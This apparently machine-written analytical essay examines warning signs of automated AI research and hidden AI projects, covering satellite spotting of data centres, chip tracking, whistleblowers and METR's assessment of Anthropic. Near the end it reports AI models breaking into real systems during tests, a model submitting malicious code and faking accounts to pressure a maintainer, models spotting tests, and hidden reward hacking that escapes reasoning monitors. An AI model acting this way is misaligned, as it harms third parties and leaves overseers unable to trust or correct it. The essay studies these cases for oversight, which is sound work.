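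They then trained transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, the researchers estimated these gains:

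| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| **All together** | **about 3,360 times** |

The first two changes save more as training runs grow. They account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The estimate is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) and leading models have many billions. It also leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

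Both studies discuss the transformer. Its inventors tested it on eight chips, which nobody outside Google could have noticed, but its advantage over the older design grew with the size of the training run, and the largest runs need a data centre. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method of this kind can look unremarkable in small experiments. A hidden group might therefore not know which of its ideas mattered until it ran larger, more visible experiments.

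So analysts can detect training at scale but may miss invention. This helps if the danger comes from one large model that learns all the abilities. It helps much less if someone downloads finished models and connects them, because that takes only enough chips to run them. Gundlach and colleagues didn't study such combinations.

Scale may also matter less in future. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding but suggests that companies may have developed methods suited to large scale because they were already building at that scale. Barnett thinks strict limits on chips could push researchers towards methods that need fewer of them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little computing power will catch up in the long run, as long as at least some improvements spread through the industry.

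### What satellites can see

Epoch AI also tracks large AI data centres from public sources. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

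Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site can use. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They think about 80% of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They have made larger errors, once estimating an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site because they mistook one kind of cooling unit for another.

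On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a possible range of 30% to 79%. When the database opened, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the share at about 15%.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so an analyst who spots the land being cleared might have more than a year's notice of new computing power. But every leading AI company is buying computing power, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so another doubling would not be unusual. Outsiders also often don't know who is using a site, because AI companies rent space under secret agreements.

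Satellite images may be better for ruling things out. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. An analyst could conclude that nobody was about to match Colossus 2 using Horinger alone, though the operator might combine several sites.

Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares what sites of different sizes look like from outside.

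| Chips (as H100s) | Power | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more, if nobody is hiding them. This limit comes from a single test, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner could put the building underground or pump its heat into a lake, and they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Barnett projects 1,000 H100s for a typical invention in 2028, which is well below the limit even for sites nobody is hiding.

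### Electricity, chips and money

Heavy, steady electricity use day and night distinguishes data centres from offices, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, which together could use more than 10,000 megawatts. A 10-megawatt AI site would show up in a power company's records but could pass for one of these mines, and a 0.1-megawatt site would be one of millions of ordinary business customers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, add that a government could build a secret data centre inside a power station.

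*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings. Few companies make the chips, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each would have 100,000 chips in total, but each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. Its argument assumes that monitoring is in place under the international agreement MIRI wants, which would halt the most dangerous AI development.

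Without such monitoring, records of who owns the chips have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. Many of these probably belong to ordinary small buyers, but a million chips would be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

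Large projects, at least, also leave a financial trace. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a 10-megawatt site would cost about $380 million. At the same rate, eight H100s would cost about $300,000, which a research grant could cover.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could report suspicious purchases of AI hardware, as they already do for possible money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. But large hardware purchases are now so common that size alone is a poor reason for suspicion. Spending on data centres and their equipment reached 1.4% of America's economic output in early 2026, double its earlier share.

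A region importing far more chips than its known data centres could use would be stronger evidence, and Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs records for such mismatches. Inspectors caught Iraq in a similar way, by comparing its imports of growth medium with what its hospitals needed. The check requires a good list of data centres, so Epoch AI's work is useful even though most of the sites it finds are harmless.

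### Why hidden projects are mainly a problem of people

Scher, who works at MIRI, asked how governments could check that nobody was breaking an international ban on certain AI research. He lists 28 possible measures in four groups:

- eight for finding hidden projects, including whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants and sting operations
- twelve for watching organisations that have declared themselves, such as resident auditors and automated reviews of their code
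- five for checking what known chips are doing
- three for stopping dangerous AI systems and methods from spreading

Scher informally ranked the measures within each group by weighing their benefits against their costs. Whistleblowers rank first for detecting hidden projects, followed by intelligence gathering on known high-risk groups and then on unknown ones. The only bulky things AI research needs are chips and data centres, and it needs few of them, so sensors have little to detect. An employee can report a project of any size and explain what it is for. Governments also know how to run informants and reward whistleblowers. America's financial regulator, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

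The number of people to watch is fairly small. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of researchers worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable AI. If a dozen of them left their jobs within a few months and none would say where they were going, an intelligence agency would have reason to investigate.

One measure for known chips would have inspectors review the code of training runs in monitored data centres for undeclared methods. A hidden group could still invent a method on eight chips, but it would risk discovery when it borrowed a large data centre to use the method at scale. The check fails if the group has its own large data centre.

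Automating AI research would remove much of the evidence that human staff leave. Suppose a secret project employs 200 researchers, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one reports it within a year is about 87%. If AI systems replace all but ten of them, the chance falls to about 10%. With fewer staff, interviews and recruiters' records would also become less useful.

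According to Scher, computing power would then be the only necessary input left to look for. If a team of AI researchers needed tens of thousands of chips, satellites might find the data centre. But Scher expects that running models will take relatively few chips, in which case a project could operate without a large staff or a large data centre.

### The cost of watching researchers

Some of these measures would be dangerous in themselves, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and phone-free offices. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, which is another point in their favour.

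Even an honest government that used lie detectors to find researchers breaking the rules would investigate mostly innocent people. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers are guilty, and the test flags 80% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. It would flag 16 guilty people and about 2,000 innocent ones. Scher thinks an unreliable test could still be useful as a prompt for further investigation, but in this example more than 99% of the people investigated would be innocent.

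Companies and governments also have secrets to protect. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that each additional check on an AI agreement may expose strategically valuable information, while limiting that exposure leaves more doubt about compliance.

### Whether detection can keep up

Allison and Herzog built a simple model of the competition between hiding and detecting secret nuclear programmes that use AI and other new technology. Hidden AI projects pose a similar problem. On an invented scale, the ability to hide starts at 20 and rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. The ability to detect starts at 50 and rises in steps, because improvements have usually followed a crisis. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's programme, and governments got better at analysing trade data after A. Q. Khan's network was exposed.

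The model estimates the chance that at least one secret weapons programme escapes detection over ten years. The usual upgrades raise the chance of detection by 9 percentage points over the decade, while a crash programme raises it by 32, starting in the first year.

| Time for hiding technology to double (early on) | Usual upgrades | Crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
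| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

The crash programme works very well against slow improvement in hiding but hardly at all against fast improvement. Its failure against fast improvement is largely built into the assumptions, since hiding can reach 120 while detection stops at 82. Under the model's formula, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months with the usual upgrades and about 17 with the crash programme. The seven-month figure comes from how fast some AI capabilities were doubling, and there is no strong reason to think the ability to conceal a uranium plant would grow at the same rate. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast.

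Their most useful finding for AI is that when hiding improves quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces the risk more than making it twice as large. Governments would lose this benefit of acting early if they waited for a crisis before they started counting chips.

Epoch AI has roughly tripled its coverage of AI sites since 2025 without a crisis to prompt it, but mostly by finding large sites whose owners weren't hiding them. Barnett cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the fall would slow as training runs got smaller, which might give governments a few more years.

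## Evidence from inside AI companies and from incidents

Automating AI research would leave fewer people who might talk about a project, but the company would still have records of how much of the work AI had done. Those records are evidence about the indicator that Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND review, considered most relevant to rapid gains. They expected outsiders relying on indirect signs to estimate this indicator far less accurately than the companies. Despite commercial reasons for secrecy, Anthropic published several figures from such records during 2026 and let METR examine many more.

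### Counting code, tasks and opinions

Code is the easiest output to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. In a later securities filing, described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude had written over 90% of September's code contributions and that engineers' daily output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

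Research speeds up less than code output does. Suppose a researcher spends half of each week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the researcher could finish at most twice as many projects. When code is easier to produce, people also try ideas they would once have thought not worth the effort, so some of the extra code probably adds little.

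In September Anthropic published a measure closer to what RAND wanted, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, chat messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow.
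2. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks and how much AI was involved.
3. A separate Claude model graded the work on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise.

In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the work entirely on its own, but it led or collaborated on more than 90%. RAND suggests rethinking plans when AI "substantially" automates more than 50% of research. Anthropic was about halfway to that threshold if only the work Claude led counts, and far past it if collaboration counts too. Counting only the work Claude led seems to fit RAND's wording better.

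The date when the lower figure passes 50% is also uncertain. Linear growth would put it in about February 2027, while the S-shaped curve common in technology adoption would probably put it no later than the end of October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes another extrapolation that has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. Using an AI model to grade AI's contribution adds further uncertainty, although the trend would still be meaningful if the grader's bias stayed the same from month to month.

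Asking staff how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raised similar doubts about another Anthropic survey, and asked what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

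*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single measure is likely to be enough and proposes more than a dozen, including how researchers spend their time, how much of a company's research budget goes on computing power instead of people, and how often AI systems try to subvert the people in charge of them. Some changes would be more worrying together than separately. For example, if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in AI's work, the need for oversight would grow as the work became less trustworthy. The paper suggests that companies report commercially sensitive measures in confidence to auditors or governments.

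### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these measures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to estimate this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work.

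METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
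| AECI, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. The measurements also cover only well-specified tasks, and AI has improved less at work that calls for judgement.

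*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. The automation figures fit this account. Claude led less than 1% of the research in February, when the acceleration had already begun, so either something else started it or AI can speed up research a good deal before it leads any.

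Readers can't check the most important part of the argument, so they have to trust the people who saw the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that something had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

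The finding also took a long time to produce, because an analyst needs several models, released or tested over many months, to measure a growth rate. The change began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate in November 2026. By then, according to METR's own figures, Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

### Reconciling twofold with tenfold

By autumn 2026 the published figures on automation at this one company ranged from 2 to more than 45.

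| What the measure counts | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | More than 45 times |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speed-up | About 12 times |
| Pace of improvement in models | About 2 times |
| Research that AI at least collaborates on | More than 90% |
| Research that AI leads | 26% |

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how the second and third rows could both be right. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.) Models improve through more computing power and better methods. If each normally supplies half the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' effort and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the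 two matter equally, researchers have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace at which methods improve. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on a roughly tenfold speed-up.

This is close to the staff's own estimate of about twelve, but both numbers are rough. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reach. If AI couldn't speed up a tenth of a researcher's original working time, such as time spent waiting for an experiment, the gain would stay below ten. Timing a sample of projects from idea to result, with and without AI, would test the claim better than another survey.

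Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, AI would reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of humans, within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the material Anthropic redacted includes the evidence on bottlenecks.

### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic's safety policy set in advance how much acceleration would count as a warning. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

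Anthropic's public risk report in August put the gain in research speed from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a gain of 1.97 times. The public statement was literally accurate, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two.

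METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, writing four days earlier, thought the observed acceleration was already enough to meet the threshold.

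Anthropic's rule is well designed in that it counts expectations, which can give more warning than waiting for a year of measurements. In Patton's terms, though, an expectation is a forecast, not an indication. Outsiders can't inspect it, and a less candid company could say it had expected no such thing. The disagreement also affects when any response was due. If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic declared the crossing almost four months late. Publishing both the observed and expected rates, with dates, would let people score the forecast later.

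### What would change researchers' minds

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers also asked the researchers what evidence would change their minds, so the answers are a small set of indicators chosen before the events of 2026.

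Coding ability came up most often. One professor wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without an error, enough to rewrite most of a widely used AI programming library. Others suggested:

- an AI system that trains a modest language model from start to finish with little human help
- a new training idea that AI proposes and then shows to work on a model with 30 billion parameters
- a tenfold speed-up for AI researchers
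- models that improve at judging research ideas in fields they haven't trained on
- AI whose reasoning people can no longer follow
- companies keeping their most advanced systems entirely to themselves

Some of these have arguably happened. The tenfold speed-up matches Cotra's estimate and the staff's own, though nobody has measured it properly. A researcher at an AI company gave the most exact answer, a time horizon of 40 hours. The researcher thought reaching it might take five more doublings at about four months each, which pointed to spring 2027. The press reported models finishing a week's work several months earlier, in November 2026, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

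Researchers still disagree even though the milestones have been reached, perhaps because each had a different milestone in mind. Those at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The researchers also disagreed about red lines. One forecaster objected that the more precisely someone defines a red line, the less it corresponds to the danger. Almost all the researchers favoured greater transparency.

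Only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, so the sample was small and not random. Still, it would be useful to ask those 25 again, now that some of the evidence they asked for has arrived, to see how many have changed their minds.

### Unreleased models and departing staff

Field and colleagues report that 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research models for internal use, but their own breakdown is less one-sided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend. The reasons for keeping models internal were mostly commercial. A company that sold its best research model would help its competitors and have less computing power left for its own experiments.

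The METR assessment gives some idea of what outsiders miss. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate of Anthropic's acceleration was about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the pace of progress. Outsiders cannot reliably tell how far ahead the unreleased models are. Even with a fixed three-month delay between finishing and releasing a model, the gap in ability would double if the pace of progress doubled.

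Outsiders may also see a jump and be unable to tell what caused it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the sudden improvement in Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

Employees could fill some of these gaps, and Scher ranked whistleblowers first among ways to find hidden projects. The best-known departures of 2026 gave the public more judgements than facts. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) also reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction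 within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

Warnings from people who have left AI companies deserve attention because these people had seen evidence that others hadn't. But a statement that a company is irresponsible is harder to check than what Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet defector, told the British about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. He described what the programme did, and investigators could follow that up. People who think their company is irresponsible are also more likely to leave whether or not a dangerous system is close. Staff who could tell a government inspector, in confidence,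 which abilities their company was combining would provide much better evidence.

### Break-ins during tests

During 2026, AI models from several companies broke into real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, which the company disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

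Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. *Anthropic стверджує, що Клод керує 26% її досліджень та розробок* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated how the agents in that incident behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

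*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute. During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyber misuse. The institute says no harm resulted.

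In the July incident, one system combined programming, use of online services, multi-step planning and an attempt to manipulate a person. Companies sell harmless versions of nearly all these abilities. In the incidents, AI attacked real targets without a person directing each step, so they are coincident indicators of that ability. They may also be leading indicators of a catastrophe, because the same behaviour in a more capable system could do far more damage.

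Earlier evidence had pointed to the abilities. RepliBench had measured several related skills in April 2025, attackers had used Claude for largely automated intrusions that year, and the companies were running these tests because they thought their models might be good at hacking. But the tests had apparently not prepared them for how models would behave when a supposed simulation turned out to be real. The institute later examined this by replaying its scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. An evaluator who had only asked the model about its values would have been wrongly reassured.

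Testers could have run the model in a sealed simulation, planted hints that the target was real, and counted how often the model stopped to check. This could have provided an earlier warning without putting anyone's computers at risk.

Incidents at four companies are stronger evidence than four reports of one incident, but they aren't independent, because the companies train their models in similar ways and most of the known cases happened during security tests, which invite attacks. To estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, analysts would need to know how many tests ran without an incident.

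### When an indicator goes quiet

The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less often. However, these models were more likely to say that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a clearer example from Google's own training. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning, which overseers often read for signs of trouble. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the open admissions would have reported a large improvement. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise a model's written reasoning.

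Soviet planners could also have learned which preparations American analysts watched for and hidden them, but only deliberately. Training can hide warning signs even when neither the developer nor the model set out to deceive anyone, because it rewards whatever avoids the penalty. Developers who use an indicator in training therefore need a second measurement that they keep out of training.

The figures Anthropic publishes about oversight have the same problem. Сизов reports that more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at the company at the same time in August. According to IT之家, an automatic system that checks their actions beforehand blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions that month, or roughly 21,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people examine about 50. A fall in the number of blocked actions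 could mean that the agents are behaving better or that they have become harder to catch.

Planting known violations among the agents' ordinary work would help distinguish these explanations. If the monitoring system caught 90% of the planted violations this year and 45% next year, while the count of detected violations halved, the actual number had probably stayed the same. METR has tested the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI by trying to defeat them. Repeating such tests with every new model would cost little compared with training one, but the planted violations would have to resemble what a more capable model would try.
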